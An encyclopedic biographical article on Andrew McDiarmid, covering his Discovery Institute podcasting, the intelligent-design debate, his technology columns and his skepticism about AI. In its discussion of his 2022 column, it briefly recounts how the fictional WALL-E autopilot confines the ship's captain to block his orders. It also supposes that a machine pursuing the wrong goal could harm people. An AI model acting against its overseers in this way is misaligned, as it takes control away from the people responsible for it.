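# Andrew McDiarmid: Discovery Institute podcast host and technology writer

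## Early career and work at the Discovery Institute

Andrew McDiarmid is a Scottish-born writer and broadcaster in Seattle. He is Director of Podcasting and a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life and the universe. Mainstream scientists reject intelligent design as a scientific theory. McDiarmid hosts the institute's podcast on the subject, ID the Future.

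McDiarmid has degrees in English and teaching, and has joined the public debate on artificial intelligence (AI) as a commentator. He writes newspaper columns on how technology affects its users and contributes to Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site that covers AI. Most of the public facts about his life come from his own pages or his employer's. He shares his name with a historian of Scottish finance.

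### From Edinburgh to Seattle

McDiarmid grew up in Edinburgh and emigrated to the United States at 11, according to the Make Meaning Podcast (2023). His biography in *Welcome to The Human Adventure*, the introductory post of his newsletter, lists a BA in English and creative writing from the University of Washington and an MA in teaching from Seattle Pacific University.

McDiarmid's longest-running project is *Simply Scottish*, which began in 1999 as a weekly live radio show of Scottish music, history and interviews and later became a podcast. According to the Make Meaning Podcast, it started as a "penance for speeding". The show gave him years of practice as a presenter before he began hosting podcasts for the Discovery Institute. Apple Podcasts lists 94 episodes of *Simply Scottish* between 2011 and 2025. They cover subjects such as the naturalist John Muir, the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt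 and Andrew Carnegie's libraries, and include a long interview with Randall Wallace, who wrote the film *Braveheart*. McDiarmid has also written on Scottish history for *The Scots Magazine*, *History Scotland* and *The Herald* in Glasgow.

### The institute and its dispute with science

The Discovery Institute divides its work among several centres. McDiarmid's podcast belongs to the Center for Science and Culture, which argues for intelligent design and is directed by Stephen Meyer. The Hoover Institution's *Stephen Meyer On Intelligent Design And The Return Of The God Hypothesis* (2021) presents Meyer's books at length. Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. Wesley J. Smith, a writer who works mainly on bioethics, heads the Center on Human Exceptionalism. The centres' staff overlap a good deal. The guest page of ID the Future lists the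 mathematician William Dembski and the software engineer Winston Ewert as fellows of both the science centre and the Bradley Center, and the biochemist Michael Denton as a fellow of both the science centre and Smith's.

Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ in kind, not only in degree, from animals and machines. Darwin argued against the part about animals in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he claimed that humans and the higher mammals have no fundamental difference in their mental faculties. To someone who holds the view, the arguments over evolution and AI look much alike, because a biologist who says that natural selection built the human mind and an engineer who says that computation can reproduce it both appeal only to ordinary physical causes. That probably explains why an institute so occupied with Darwin also runs a centre on AI. Human exceptionalism alone doesn't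 imply any limit on what machines will be able to do. To predict one, its supporters have to add that a particular task, such as writing a good poem, requires something only humans have, and events can prove that added claim wrong.

The case for design is an argument by analogy, which Casey Luskin, a geologist and lawyer who is associate director of the Center for Science and Culture, discussed with McDiarmid in ID the Future's *Casey Luskin on the Rising Tide of Intelligent Design Research* (2025). People routinely produce things, such as sentences and computer code, that are both complex, meaning improbable, and specified, meaning that they match a pattern. Luskin finds the same combination in living cells and infers a mind behind it. His example is an estimate by the molecular biologist Douglas Axe that about one in 10⁷⁷ amino acid sequences gives a working version of one bacterial enzyme.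 He also argues from "irreducible complexity", the claim that some molecular machines need several parts in place before they work at all. The standard example is the flagellum, the rotating tail that drives many bacteria.

Biologists answer that evolution does not have to assemble a whole enzyme or flagellum at random, because natural selection keeps small changes that already work and later adapts old parts to new uses. In 2004 the school district in Dover, Pennsylvania, ordered teachers to read out a statement criticising evolution and pointing pupils to an intelligent-design textbook. McKee recounts this in *Over 20 years since Kitzmiller v. Dover, the war against Intelligent Design* (2026) and adds that scientists had not seriously disputed the truth of evolution for decades. Parents sued, and in December 2005 the federal judge John E. Jones III ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent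 design is not science and that the policy violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. Woodill, in *The Christian Core of Intelligent Design*, argues that Christian doctrine is the essence of the theory and that its proponents understate this when they call it merely compatible with some religious beliefs. Luskin gave the institute's reply on ID the Future, saying that the judge got many things wrong, that nobody has yet published a step-by-step account of how the flagellum arose, and that design theorists correctly predicted uses for "junk" DNA. For the last point he cites the ENCODE project, which in 2012 reported biochemical function in 80% of the human genome. But ENCODE counted any reproducible biochemical activity as function, whether or not the organism needs it, so the prediction is far less secure than Luskin makes it sound.

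### From press officer to host

McDiarmid was working at the institute by February 2013, though the date he joined is unclear. That month he wrote to the geologist Callan Bentley, offering $100 and a free book for the use of a photograph of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil site, in Meyer's forthcoming *Darwin's Doubt*. He signed as Media Relations Specialist and assistant to Meyer. Bentley declined, told him the book sounded like pseudoscience, and posted the whole correspondence on his blog.

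McDiarmid had only asked for a picture, but he stayed to argue. He quoted Darwin on the need to balance the facts on both sides of a question. When Bentley wrote that an idea which cannot pass peer review is not science, McDiarmid asked who controls peer review and said that scientific revolutions are never welcomed gladly. Bentley answered that good ideas do get published, even if some, like plate tectonics, take a couple of decades, and that publication only means an idea will be considered. Bentley's argument is stronger. Scientists resist bad ideas as well as good ones, so their resistance to intelligent design doesn't show which kind it is.

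His titles changed slowly after that. Point of View's *Andrew McDiarmid*, a radio guest page from August 2020, lists him as a media specialist at the Center for Science and Culture. Faith Radio's *McDiarmid, Andrew* (2021), from December 2021, lists him as a senior fellow, media relations specialist and assistant to Meyer, so the fellowship probably began between those dates. Focus on the Family Canada's *Andrew McDiarmid*, an undated profile, shows that he was contributing to Mind Matters while he was Meyer's assistant, so his writing on AI developed alongside a press job. He became Director of Podcasting later.

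He also came to the podcast gradually. Programme notes from about the end of 2011, preserved in Digital Podcast's *Intelligent Design The Future show*, name three other interviewers, Luskin, David Boze and Jay Richards (whom McDiarmid later interviewed about AI). By July 2015 he was on the air, asking Meyer to clear up two points from a radio debate in ID the Future's *Stephen Meyer Expounds On Recent Debate With Alex Berezow* (2015). Around 2020, ID the Future's *Latest Episodes* listed him as interviewer on three consecutive episodes, 1327 to 1329. Jonathan Witt, who runs the institute's press, recalled in ID the Future's *Science & Suspense* (2026) that he had worked behind the scenes on the show for a while before handing it over to McDiarmid.

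### ID the Future

ID the Future consists mostly of interviews, with some readings and solo commentaries. Some early episodes ran for less than four minutes, while the interviews of 2025 and 2026 usually last between twenty and fifty. Episode 2102 came out on 30 August 2025 and episode 2256 on 24 August 2026, a rate of about three a week, including some repeats from the archive. McDiarmid also raises money for the podcast. In December 2025 he opened an episode by asking listeners to become donors, since the institute "depends wholly on donations".

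Most of his regular guests are colleagues. Of the 22 people profiled on the guest page of ID the Future, 20 hold a post or fellowship at the Discovery Institute. They include the biochemist Michael Behe and the philosopher David Berlinski, and many have doctorates in science. The guests know their material and discuss it in technical detail, but the show seldom features anyone who disagrees with them.

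An episode from September 2025 illustrates how he works. It began as an opinion piece for the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. McDiarmid's *Marvel's Fantastic Four* notes that a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appears in the heroes' home in a post-credits scene, and argues that people so ready to die for one another are unlikely to be committed materialists. Mind Matters' *Would the Fantastic Four adopt a ruthless theory of life?* shared the article with its readers. McDiarmid then turned the theme into a solo commentary, ID the Future's *From Fantastic Four to First Causes* (2025). Commenters had objected that love and self-sacrifice have ordinary evolutionary roots, and he raised their objections with Luskin in ID the Future's *Which Origins Theory Better Explains Altruism and Morality?* (2025).

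McDiarmid was fair to the objectors, reading two of their comments aloud at some length. Luskin replied that evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by its past usefulness for survival and reproduction, can account for anything, including both sharing and stealing, and both fear of water and swimming. He said that a theory that explains both a behaviour and its opposite predicts neither. He also cited the philosopher of biology Subrena Smith, who argues that the field must show that the mental structures behind a behaviour today are the same ones that evolved for that purpose long ago, and doubts that it can.

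These criticisms are serious, and people on the field's own side have made them too, but they do little to support design. Luskin granted that evolution explains the fear of snakes well enough, then said that a designer who wanted people to survive would have given them the same fear. A designer with unstated aims can account for sharing and stealing just as easily, so by Luskin's own test, design predicts nothing here either. McDiarmid did not raise this with him. Instead, he added a further criticism of evolutionary psychology from the writer Denyse O'Leary, that a theory cannot fail a test if it explains every behaviour after the fact.

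He is more at ease when there is nothing to dispute. In ID the Future's *Composing the Cosmos* (2026), he talked to Hannah Parrott, who wrote the music for *The Story of Everything*, a documentary that presents evidence of a mind behind the universe. They compared favourite film scores, and he mentioned what *Braveheart* had meant to him as a Scot and asked how she kept her music from drowning out the scientists. He played clips from the film and closed by telling listeners where to buy tickets. He was just as friendly in a solo piece on the history of the multiverse idea, "from Epicurus to comic books", in the words of ID the Future's listing.

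The show also promotes the institute's other outlets, including Evolution News, the daily news and commentary site of the Center for Science and Culture. Rob Crowther, the institute's communications director, recounted the site's history in ID the Future's *Evolution News Evolves* (2025), which McDiarmid hosted. Crowther had proposed a blog in 2004 so that the institute could correct press reports and explain intelligent design in its own words. The site opened that December and grew to more than 14,000 articles by nearly 200 contributors. In September 2025 it became Science and Culture Today, because the old name no longer fitted its range of subjects. McDiarmid called the new name a masterstroke of strategy. Crowther also said that intelligent design had gone from one peer-reviewed paper in 2004 to more than 300, though the count gives little indication of how other scientists received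 them. Bentley had looked at an earlier version of the list of papers in 2013 and found mostly philosophy, small reinterpretations of biochemistry and complaints about Darwin.

McDiarmid seems to have mainly promoted Evolution News. He put its address at the bottom of his emails in 2013 and sent Bentley two of its articles to support his view of peer review. His biography lists Mind Matters as the institute site he writes for and doesn't mention Evolution News.

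The podcast has also covered AI. In May 2025, according to My Podcast Data, it rebroadcast a Mind Matters conversation on whether evolutionary processes can explain human creativity. That August, McDiarmid and Berlinski discussed the computing pioneer Alan Turing in ID the Future's *David Berlinski on the Immaterial, Alan Turing, and the Mystery of Life* (2025). In March 2026, ID the Future began carrying a monthly episode from a sister podcast, starting with a 90-minute episode on why AI's imitation of people does not amount to knowledge.

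## How he came to write about technology

McDiarmid explained what drew him to the subject in two July 2022 podcast interviews with Robert J. Marks, an engineer who directs the Walter Bradley Center. McDiarmid's employer later combined the interviews on its site into one episode, Mind Matters' *Navigating the Technological Age*. McDiarmid said he had been studying technology for about five years, which puts the start around 2017. He had wanted to know how devices were affecting him and his family, and how to bring up his children around them, so he began by looking up what "technology" meant.

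He traced the word "technology" to a Greek term for art or skill, and to an older root, *teks*, meaning to weave or fabricate, which also gave English "textile" and "text". He concluded that technology is the skill people use to make useful things, and that people who use a tool have this skill as well as its maker. But a word's history isn't evidence of how much control anyone has over a phone. He stretched the point further with Psalm 139, in which God knits the psalmist together in the womb. The Hebrew verb can also mean to weave, and McDiarmid told Marks that it "is the same word as technology", although the two words share a meaning and come from unrelated languages.

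By the summer of 2020 he had a blog, *Authentic: Thinking and Thriving in the Digital Age*, and Point of View listed articles by him in Technoskeptic, a magazine critical of technology, and in two West Coast newspapers. That July he wrote *Our Technology Can Glorify God. Here's How* (2020) for BreakPoint, a Christian commentary site. In it he objected to the industry's phrase "end user" because it suggests a person to whom things happen. He told readers to attend first to their relationship with God, then to ask whether each device was a wise use of time, encouraged them to think for themselves or was making them lazy.

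He used digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri as his test case. He feared that people who let them do some of their thinking would not know where to stop, and that their minds would grow duller. As evidence, he mentioned research suggesting that varied mental activity protects the ageing brain. But this research does not show that asking Alexa a question is harmful, since a person can put the saved effort into something harder.

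In October 2021 he made a similar case, without the theology, in the Houston Chronicle. The column, which his employer reprinted in Mind Matters as *Are We Really Luddites Just for Logging Off?* (2021), defends the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They objected to factory owners using machinery to replace skilled workers with cheaper labour, and McDiarmid thought it unfair to use their name for anyone who quits social media. He advised readers who are called Luddites to reply that they are the boss of their own technology. That reply could not have saved a Luddite's living, because the owners set the wages. McDiarmid partly allowed for this by welcoming calls to regulate the largest technology companies.

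By the time he spoke to Marks, he had found a theory and begun writing for the New York Post. He was also a regular columnist for Newsmax, a conservative news outlet.

### Ellul and technique

The theory came from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian. McDiarmid told Marks that he was "fully on board" with Ellul's account of the problem and the solution, and wanted to pass it on to a new generation. He gave Ellul's dates as 1911 to 1994, but Ellul was born in 1912, the year given in an editor's note in Mind Matters' *Taking Our Lives Back from Big Tech, a Step at a Time* (2022).

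Ellul's main idea is technique, which McDiarmid explained as the practical methods people apply to tasks. Before the Industrial Revolution, he said, these methods varied from place to place, changed slowly, and served beauty as well as use. Then machines began to replace human muscle and mind, and efficiency became the chief aim. People looked for the one best way to do each task, and everyone else had to conform to it. McDiarmid said "Big Tech" controls these methods today. He argued that a search company supplies information and also decides how people look for it. He said the same of shopping, news, medicine and friendship.

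Ellul's own definition of technique is stricter. *The Technological Society* (1954), in the translation that Mind Matters quotes, defines it as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency". McDiarmid told Marks that technique is not bad in itself and does harm when a company with the wrong values controls it. But Ellul made efficiency part of the definition, so a change of owner would not remove it. Forsberg (2024), in *Being Human in a Tech.Society*, describes technology in Ellul's thought as an autonomous force and adds that people who pursue efficiency come to adopt it as a value of their own. Ellul also gave governments a large role, while McDiarmid mentioned the state only in passing. In a passage that Mind Matters (2023) quotes, Ellul wrote that a state that takes up one technique gradually brings in the rest, whether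 or not it intends to.

McDiarmid came close to Ellul's view when he said that technique now moves too fast for people to control, but then he named the companies that control it. If companies do control it, customers can take control back by choosing other products, or a better owner can put things right. But if Ellul is correct, a better owner would face the same competition and make much the same choices. McDiarmid's view is much more hopeful than Ellul's, and it is easier to act on because customers and courts can hold a company to account for a particular decision.

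He was equally cautious about whether technology is neutral. When Marks suggested that computers, dishwashers and cars are neither good nor bad in themselves, McDiarmid said he was not sure he would go that far, because the world might be better off without some inventions. Asked for an example, he chose the iPhone. He would not say that Apple should never have invented it, but he wondered whether anyone there had stopped to ask if they should, and cited a similar line from *Jurassic Park*. Someone who thinks all tools are neutral could agree with this complaint, since it is about careless inventors. McDiarmid also accepted neutrality as "a good place to start" for people sorting out their own habits.

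### Authentic technology

McDiarmid's remedy, which he calls authentic technology, has three steps. The first is to renew one's understanding by learning what technology means and how devices affect their users. He took encouragement from a remark he attributes to Ellul, that people are most free when they become conscious of what determines their lives.

The second step, reset, takes longest. A person first switches things off and asks large questions, such as "Why am I here?" and what they want to do with their time on earth. They then go through their devices and ask of each, as he put it in Mind Matters' *Who Controls the Tech?*, "Does this technology positively or negatively affect my" time, energy, relationships, memory, finances, marriage or children. He applies the same question to platforms, subscriptions and whole companies. In what he calls the purge, the person gets rid of whatever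 does not serve their purpose.

The last step is to release one's potential. The person applies the same test to each new product, asking whether the present one is already enough, and spends the recovered time on relationships, learning, raising a family and producing more than one consumes. McDiarmid calls this the human adventure, a phrase he borrowed from Ellul and also uses as the name of his newsletter.

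Suppose a father decides that he wants unhurried evenings with his children and time to practise the fiddle. He learns how the makers of his smartphone try to hold his attention, then works through the list. Using the phone to ring his sister helps his relationships, but scrolling at dinner harms them. It saves him time on the road, but he loses an hour to it in bed each night. He keeps the phone, deletes two apps and cancels a subscription to a game. He spends the extra hour on the fiddle, and when a new model comes out he asks whether he needs more storage than he has.

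The method takes little effort and makes people decide what they want before they choose what to buy. It has no rule for mixed answers like the father's, so the result depends almost entirely on the purpose he chose at the start. For McDiarmid that purpose is religious. One of his big questions is who or what is responsible for life in the universe, which is also the subject of his podcast, and his list of good uses of time includes honouring the universe's designer. But he added "if you see that there is one", and he agreed with Marks that each person's goals depend on their own beliefs. Someone without religious faith could use the steps unchanged.

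McDiarmid cited no study of people who had tried the steps to show whether they work. Earlier in 2022 he had twice interviewed his friend Doug Smith, the Christian author of a book on how screens shape desires. In the first interview, which Mind Matters summarises, Smith described families in restaurants all looking at their screens and drivers nearly crashing because of their phones. He also mentioned a photograph of Ukrainians on their phones as they waited for a train to safety. This is a poor example, because people fleeing a war may well need news of the trains or of their relatives. The second interview, Mind Matters' *How to Sever Big Tech's Strings*, covered remedies, including time outdoors and a return to creative work.

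Smith held that technology companies manipulate people into spending more hours on screens than a full-time job takes. McDiarmid repeated the charge to Marks, saying that designers had studied psychology and taken tips from casinos. He also said, following Smith, that their motive was power, not money. But money seems enough to explain it, since a company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. And if the products are as addictive as the two men believe, a list of questions is a weak defence, because the user has to answer them with the same judgement that the product is wearing down.

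McDiarmid told Marks that he hoped to turn these ideas into a book. His biographies at Mind Matters and in Salvo, a Christian magazine, don't mention one, so he has probably not published it.

### Two columns in the New York Post

On 7 May 2022, shortly after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter, the New York Post published McDiarmid's column "Big Tech is subtly controlling our lives—and we need to fight back". Denyse O'Leary's *Can Elon Musk Really Stop Big Tech From Controlling Us?* (Mind Matters, 2022) quotes its main passages. His examples of control were a "pregnant man" emoji that Apple had added to its keyboards and a Google feature that, he wrote, "autocorrects" words such as "landlord" and "housewife". Neither is very sinister, since nobody has to use an emoji and Google's feature only suggested other words, which a writer could ignore.

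His complaint about Twitter was more serious, because a company that removes posts does limit what people can say and read. Drawing on Ellul, he argued that a natural environment lets people pursue their own goals, such as an education or a family, and that Twitter's "arbitrary censorship" prevented this. He called Musk's purchase a great example of pushing back, and listed Musk's promises to protect free speech, publish the site's algorithms and remove bots. Ellul's work would have given him reasons to doubt that the purchase was such an example. Musk took over that October, and the service kept competing for users' attention under an owner who could set the rules himself.

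The second column appeared on 31 December 2022, and McDiarmid's employer reprinted it in Mind Matters as *If You Make One Resolution in 2023, It Should Be This* (2023). McDiarmid noticed that people now take out their phones whenever they have to wait more than ten seconds, and he suggested that they spend the time thinking instead. They could start with two minutes at the petrol pump and work up to 20 minutes in a quiet place once a week, keeping a journal of what came to mind.

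He relied on six experiments with 259 university students in Japan and Britain, which Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues (2022) reported in *Thinking about thinking*. In the basic version, students learned that they would sit alone with nothing to do, and predicted how enjoyable and engaging they would find it. They handed over their phones and watches, sat through the wait, and rated the experience. The ratings run from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages and leaves out three students whose wait was interrupted.

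| What the students did | Students | Predicted | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat in a seminar room for 20 minutes (Japan) | 30 | 2.67 | 3.34 |
| The same, with no prediction beforehand (Japan) | 33 | – | 3.71 |
| Sat in a dark booth with noise-proof headphones for 20 minutes (Japan) | 30 | 2.80 | 3.73 |
| Sat in a room for 3 or 20 minutes (Japan) | 63 | 2.70 | 3.62 |
| Sat in a room for 20 minutes (Britain) | 40 | 3.38 | 4.66 |
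| Sat and thought for 20 minutes, for comparison with news (Japan) | 30 | 2.89 | 3.75 |
| Read online news for 20 minutes (Japan) | 30 | 4.03 | 4.01 |

Each group that predicted how much it would enjoy sitting and thinking enjoyed it more than expected. Relief at finishing does not explain the whole gap, because the British students' rating partway through was also higher than they had predicted.

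McDiarmid reported this main result accurately but left out how modest the enjoyment was. Only the British group rated the wait above the midpoint, and Hatano and colleagues stress that they are not claiming thinking is very enjoyable. He also left out the comparison with news, the part closest to his subject. Given a choice of two lotteries, 87% of the students chose the one that made reading news more likely, but afterwards the ratings of those who read news and those who went without it did not differ significantly. With 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, the students who went without news seem to have lost little, which is a decent reason to take McDiarmid's advice. The result does not show that phone users are missing "a better kind of mental reward", as he suggests, and none of the students used a phone or social media during the wait.

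The column then lists the benefits of daydreaming, mind wandering and nostalgia, most of which Hatano and colleagues also mention. They also warn that some people left alone with their thoughts fall into a cycle of negative ones, which would have been useful for his readers to know. McDiarmid's statement that "we're designed to think" is his own interpretation of the findings.

### Teenagers and phones

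McDiarmid mostly recommends self-control for adults, but he also wants laws to protect children. He set out this view in an interview on conservative host Michael Medved's radio show, reported in Mind Matters' *Andrew McDiarmid on Teens and Smartphones* (2024). He said the trouble began in about 2010, when social media started to cut into teenagers' sleep and time together in person, and he accused the companies of knowingly making addictive products. He supported a planned Utah law requiring parental consent for anyone aged 13 to 17 to open a social media account, and he urged parents not to give their children smartphones.

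Mind Matters called his account "in line with the data" and cited the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who dates the rise in mental illness among teenagers to around 2012. The timing is suggestive but does not prove cause and effect. National Elf Service's *Should we wait until age 13 before giving our kids a smartphone?* describes the evidence behind Haidt's 2024 book on the subject as "less than compelling". Governments have acted anyway. Under official guidance in 2026, all schools in England were to be free of mobile phones by default.

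McDiarmid argued that the law already sets minimum ages for driving, voting, joining the military and smoking, so it should set one for social media too. Smoking is the weakest of these comparisons, because the harm from tobacco is far better established than the harm from social media. Voting is a better one, because the voting age rests on a judgement about maturity. He could defend an age limit for social media in the same way without first settling the dispute over Haidt's data.

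## First work on artificial intelligence, to 2023

McDiarmid began "tuning into AI" after he watched a video of a robot dog jumping over some obstacles and walking round others. In Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021), he told the computer scientist Erik Larson that the video had made him wonder whether machines were getting smarter. Larson, unimpressed, said that such robots learn to detect edges and surfaces from ever larger sets of images, and that the makers had probably run this one through the course 50 or 150 times before filming it. Until 2023 McDiarmid took most of his ideas about AI from people who, like Larson, had ties to the Discovery Institute and thought the technology was overrated.

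### Jay Richards on Kurzweil

In the autumn of 2019 the institute held COSM, a technology conference, near Seattle. One speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that a "singularity" is coming, when machines will equal human intelligence and then quickly surpass it. According to Mind Matters, Kurzweil told the conference that computers would overtake people by 2029 (*Jay Richards*, 2019) and that people would merge with them by 2045 (*Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*). Other speakers disagreed. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni warned, "Don't mistake a clear view for a short distance" (COSM, *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer or Impossible?*).

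McDiarmid interviewed the philosopher Jay Richards at COSM for the ID the Future episode *Jay Richards at COSM Talks Kurzweil and Strong AI* (29 October 2019). Richards had edited a book of arguments between Kurzweil and his critics about 18 years earlier. He told McDiarmid that people know directly that they are agents. He said they can tell coercion from free choice, and that when they blame one another for bad choices, they assume the person could have chosen otherwise. Richards concluded that everyone, including atheists, already knows that people are more than machines. He saw no need to worry that machines will replace people, "because they're not what we are".

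That conclusion doesn't follow. Many philosophers think people can be responsible for their choices and still be wholly physical, so someone who blames a thief doesn't have to accept Richards's view of the mind. Even if Richards is right about the mind, a machine can take over a person's work without resembling a person, just as cars replaced horses.

Richards did agree with Kurzweil that tools change the people who use them. He said that people who can read tend to remember less than people did before writing, and that screens are now changing their users. McDiarmid later based his own warning about AI on a similar idea.

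### Larson and Gilder on the limits of computers

Larson had founded two AI companies with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. McDiarmid interviewed him about his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which McDiarmid admitted he had not finished reading. Mind Matters' listing, *Hyping Artificial Intelligence Hinders Innovation* (2021), dates the episode's release to 2 December 2021, but they probably recorded it some months earlier, since McDiarmid said the book had just come out.

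Larson based his argument on the differences between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal. Induction draws a rule from examples, such as concluding that swans are white after seeing many white ones. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when a person finds a wet kitchen floor beside a running washing machine and guesses that the machine is leaking. Larson said that programmers had managed deduction with hand-written rules and induction with large data sets, but that nobody had "a clue" how to program abduction, which people use in every conversation.

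This describes the recommendation systems of the time quite well. McDiarmid had noticed that when he tried a song by a new artist and disliked it, the service kept offering him similar artists. But the description is less convincing as an account of a permanent limit on machines. A review of the book for the Independent Institute, a Californian think tank, objects that researchers still disagree about what abduction is, and that Larson uses it as "a kind of catch-all for human intelligence". If so, the claim that machines lack abduction means only that they lack human intelligence.

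Some of the examples are also out of date. Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021), a report of a talk by Larson, gives the example of a speaker telling an audience that computers do impressive things but that "they" will never achieve AI. Readers use their knowledge of the world to tell that "they" means the computers. Language models now routinely work out such pronouns. Larson also told McDiarmid that AI had reached the limit of what more data could do, and that driverless cars were not coming "anytime soon". By the end of 2024, Waymo was selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

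McDiarmid's other authority was George Gilder, a writer on economics and technology who co-founded the Discovery Institute. In *Gaming AI* (2020), Gilder argues that computers win at games like Go because there "the map is the territory", as Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven't Created True Thinking Machines* puts it, meaning that the symbols the computer handles are the whole game. Elsewhere, symbols only stand for things, and Gilder thinks it is a mistake to assume that symbols reliably match the things they stand for. He also told Robert Marks that one human brain has about as many connections as the whole internet and runs on 12 to 14 watts, while the internet needs billions of watts. These figures show that the brain is very efficient, but not that a machine could never match it. Gilder nevertheless holds that general intelligence in a machine is "not only infeasible, but impossible",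 in the words of another review for the Independent Institute.

Larson and Gilder disagree more than McDiarmid's use of them suggests. Larson told McDiarmid that he didn't know what a mind was and had deliberately left such questions out of the book. He still worked in AI and hoped that researchers would find a better method. Gilder thinks no method can succeed, partly because he believes that God created people in his own image, to be creative and conscious. An engineer could refute Larson's 2021 argument by building a system that makes good guesses, but almost no invention could disprove Gilder's belief about the mind.

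### Two columns on the singularity

McDiarmid used their ideas in two columns for Newsmax. The earlier one is almost certainly Mind Matters' *Isn't It Time for an Artificial Intelligence Reality Check?*, which Newsmax published on 10 September 2021. In 2022 he mentioned having "reported last year" on the singularity, and the two columns share nearly identical sentences about a missing bridge between today's AI and human intelligence.

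The 2021 column mostly summarizes Larson's book. It blames Alan Turing for reducing intelligence to problem-solving, and says that later researchers inherited the mistake, leaving out the body, the surroundings, other people and culture, all of which human intelligence depends on. McDiarmid also connects AI to Darwin. He says Darwin's account of human origins helped to redefine human nature when some people were coming to see the mind as a complicated machine.

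He then quoted the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. McDiarmid was right to doubt this, because 2023 passed without it. But a missed deadline is weak evidence that superhuman intelligence will never be created, and at this stage McDiarmid did not quite say that it wouldn't be. He ended by calling on researchers to start again from a fuller understanding of human intelligence.

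He was more definite in the second column, Mind Matters' *Will AI Overtake Humans?* (2022), which Newsmax published on 19 May 2022. He defines the singularity as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and "begins to rule humanity and eventually the entire universe". He tells readers they can relax because "it's not going to happen". Futurists, he says, assume there is a bridge from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, to humans' general intelligence, which can handle any kind. "But no such bridge exists," he writes, and researchers are not even on the right road to one. He grants that AI does very well at carefully defined tasks, such as games, data synthesis and protein folding.

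Almost none of this is McDiarmid's own. He cites Larson for the missing bridge but doesn't mention abduction, so the reader never learns why the bridge is missing. He says readers can "take George Gilder's word for it". Gilder had told Marks that AI can perform "with tremendous speed and efficiency" but "doesn't begin to threaten human minds", and both phrases appear in the column without quotation marks. McDiarmid introduces Gilder as one of the most influential thinkers of the past 40 years but doesn't mention that Gilder helped found the Discovery Institute, which employs McDiarmid.

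McDiarmid himself warns that AI could still get the better of people "if we give it permission to do our thinking for us". His example is the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), in which humans who have forgotten how to walk cruise through space in armchairs while machines feed and entertain them. Machines choose their meals, hairstyles and clothes, and when the screens suggest something new, everyone obeys at once. McDiarmid says they are "still a vanquished people", even though no hostile intelligence has conquered them.

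He sees the beginnings of the same thing in Alexa, satellite navigation, fitness trackers and the apps that decide whose posts people read. He adds that companies and governments use AI for loan applications, hiring, medical decisions and crime prevention. He concludes that people can either use AI to extend their abilities while protecting their own thinking, or get into the armchair.

This is a better argument than the one he borrowed, and it develops the worry about digital assistants that he had expressed in 2020. In his examples, a driver chooses to follow satellite navigation and can practise with a paper map, but a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software never gave it permission to do anything. The column's full title says that AI will overtake humans "Only If We Let It". That fits the driver's situation but doesn't help the applicant, who needs a fair bank or a law.

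McDiarmid also leaves out the part of the film where the ship's autopilot, following an old secret order, locks up the captain to stop him from taking everyone home to Earth. The passengers have relied on machines for so long that they are poorly prepared to resist. McDiarmid presents dependence on machines, rather than a machine takeover, as the danger, but in *WALL-E* dependence makes a takeover easier.

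### The reprint after ChatGPT

Mind Matters ran McDiarmid's column again in June 2023 as *AI Could Take Us Over*. The new version adds two subheadings but makes the same argument, and doesn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. It still opens with "As I reported last year", though the earlier column was by then nearly two years old.

ChatGPT would have been a much better example for McDiarmid than a Bluetooth tracker, because a pupil who asks it for an essay does hand over some thinking. ChatGPT was also a reason to reconsider the missing bridge, because the same program could write essays, translate and write code.

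Larson returned to the subject in Mind Matters' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen*. He pointed out that a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and has no feelings about how people treat it. He expected "very bad actors" to use powerful machines against markets or the power grid, but would "bet the farm" that the machines would never come alive or develop motives of their own that could put them at odds with people. He is right that skill doesn't imply feeling, but a machine that pursues the wrong goal could do harm without being alive, just as a chess program works against its opponent without having feelings.

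### Testing the missing bridge

Protein folding is a fair test of McDiarmid's claim because he chose the example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 2022 the leading program for predicting that shape was AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind had built for that purpose, so he was right to call this narrow AI.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Unlike prediction, design starts with a function, such as binding to a target molecule, and the model looks for a chain that will fold into a suitable shape. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

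The result shows that a general-purpose model can also do work that once required specialised systems, so McDiarmid's distinction between narrow and general AI no longer fits the machines. The result is also a problem for Gilder, because a protein design, unlike a move in a game, can look perfect on a screen and still fail in the laboratory. But success with proteins does not show that a model can do everything a person can.

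The research group Epoch AI has looked for that wider ability by giving models its own staff's work. In October 2026 it set six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in another test met the employee standard. Those six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

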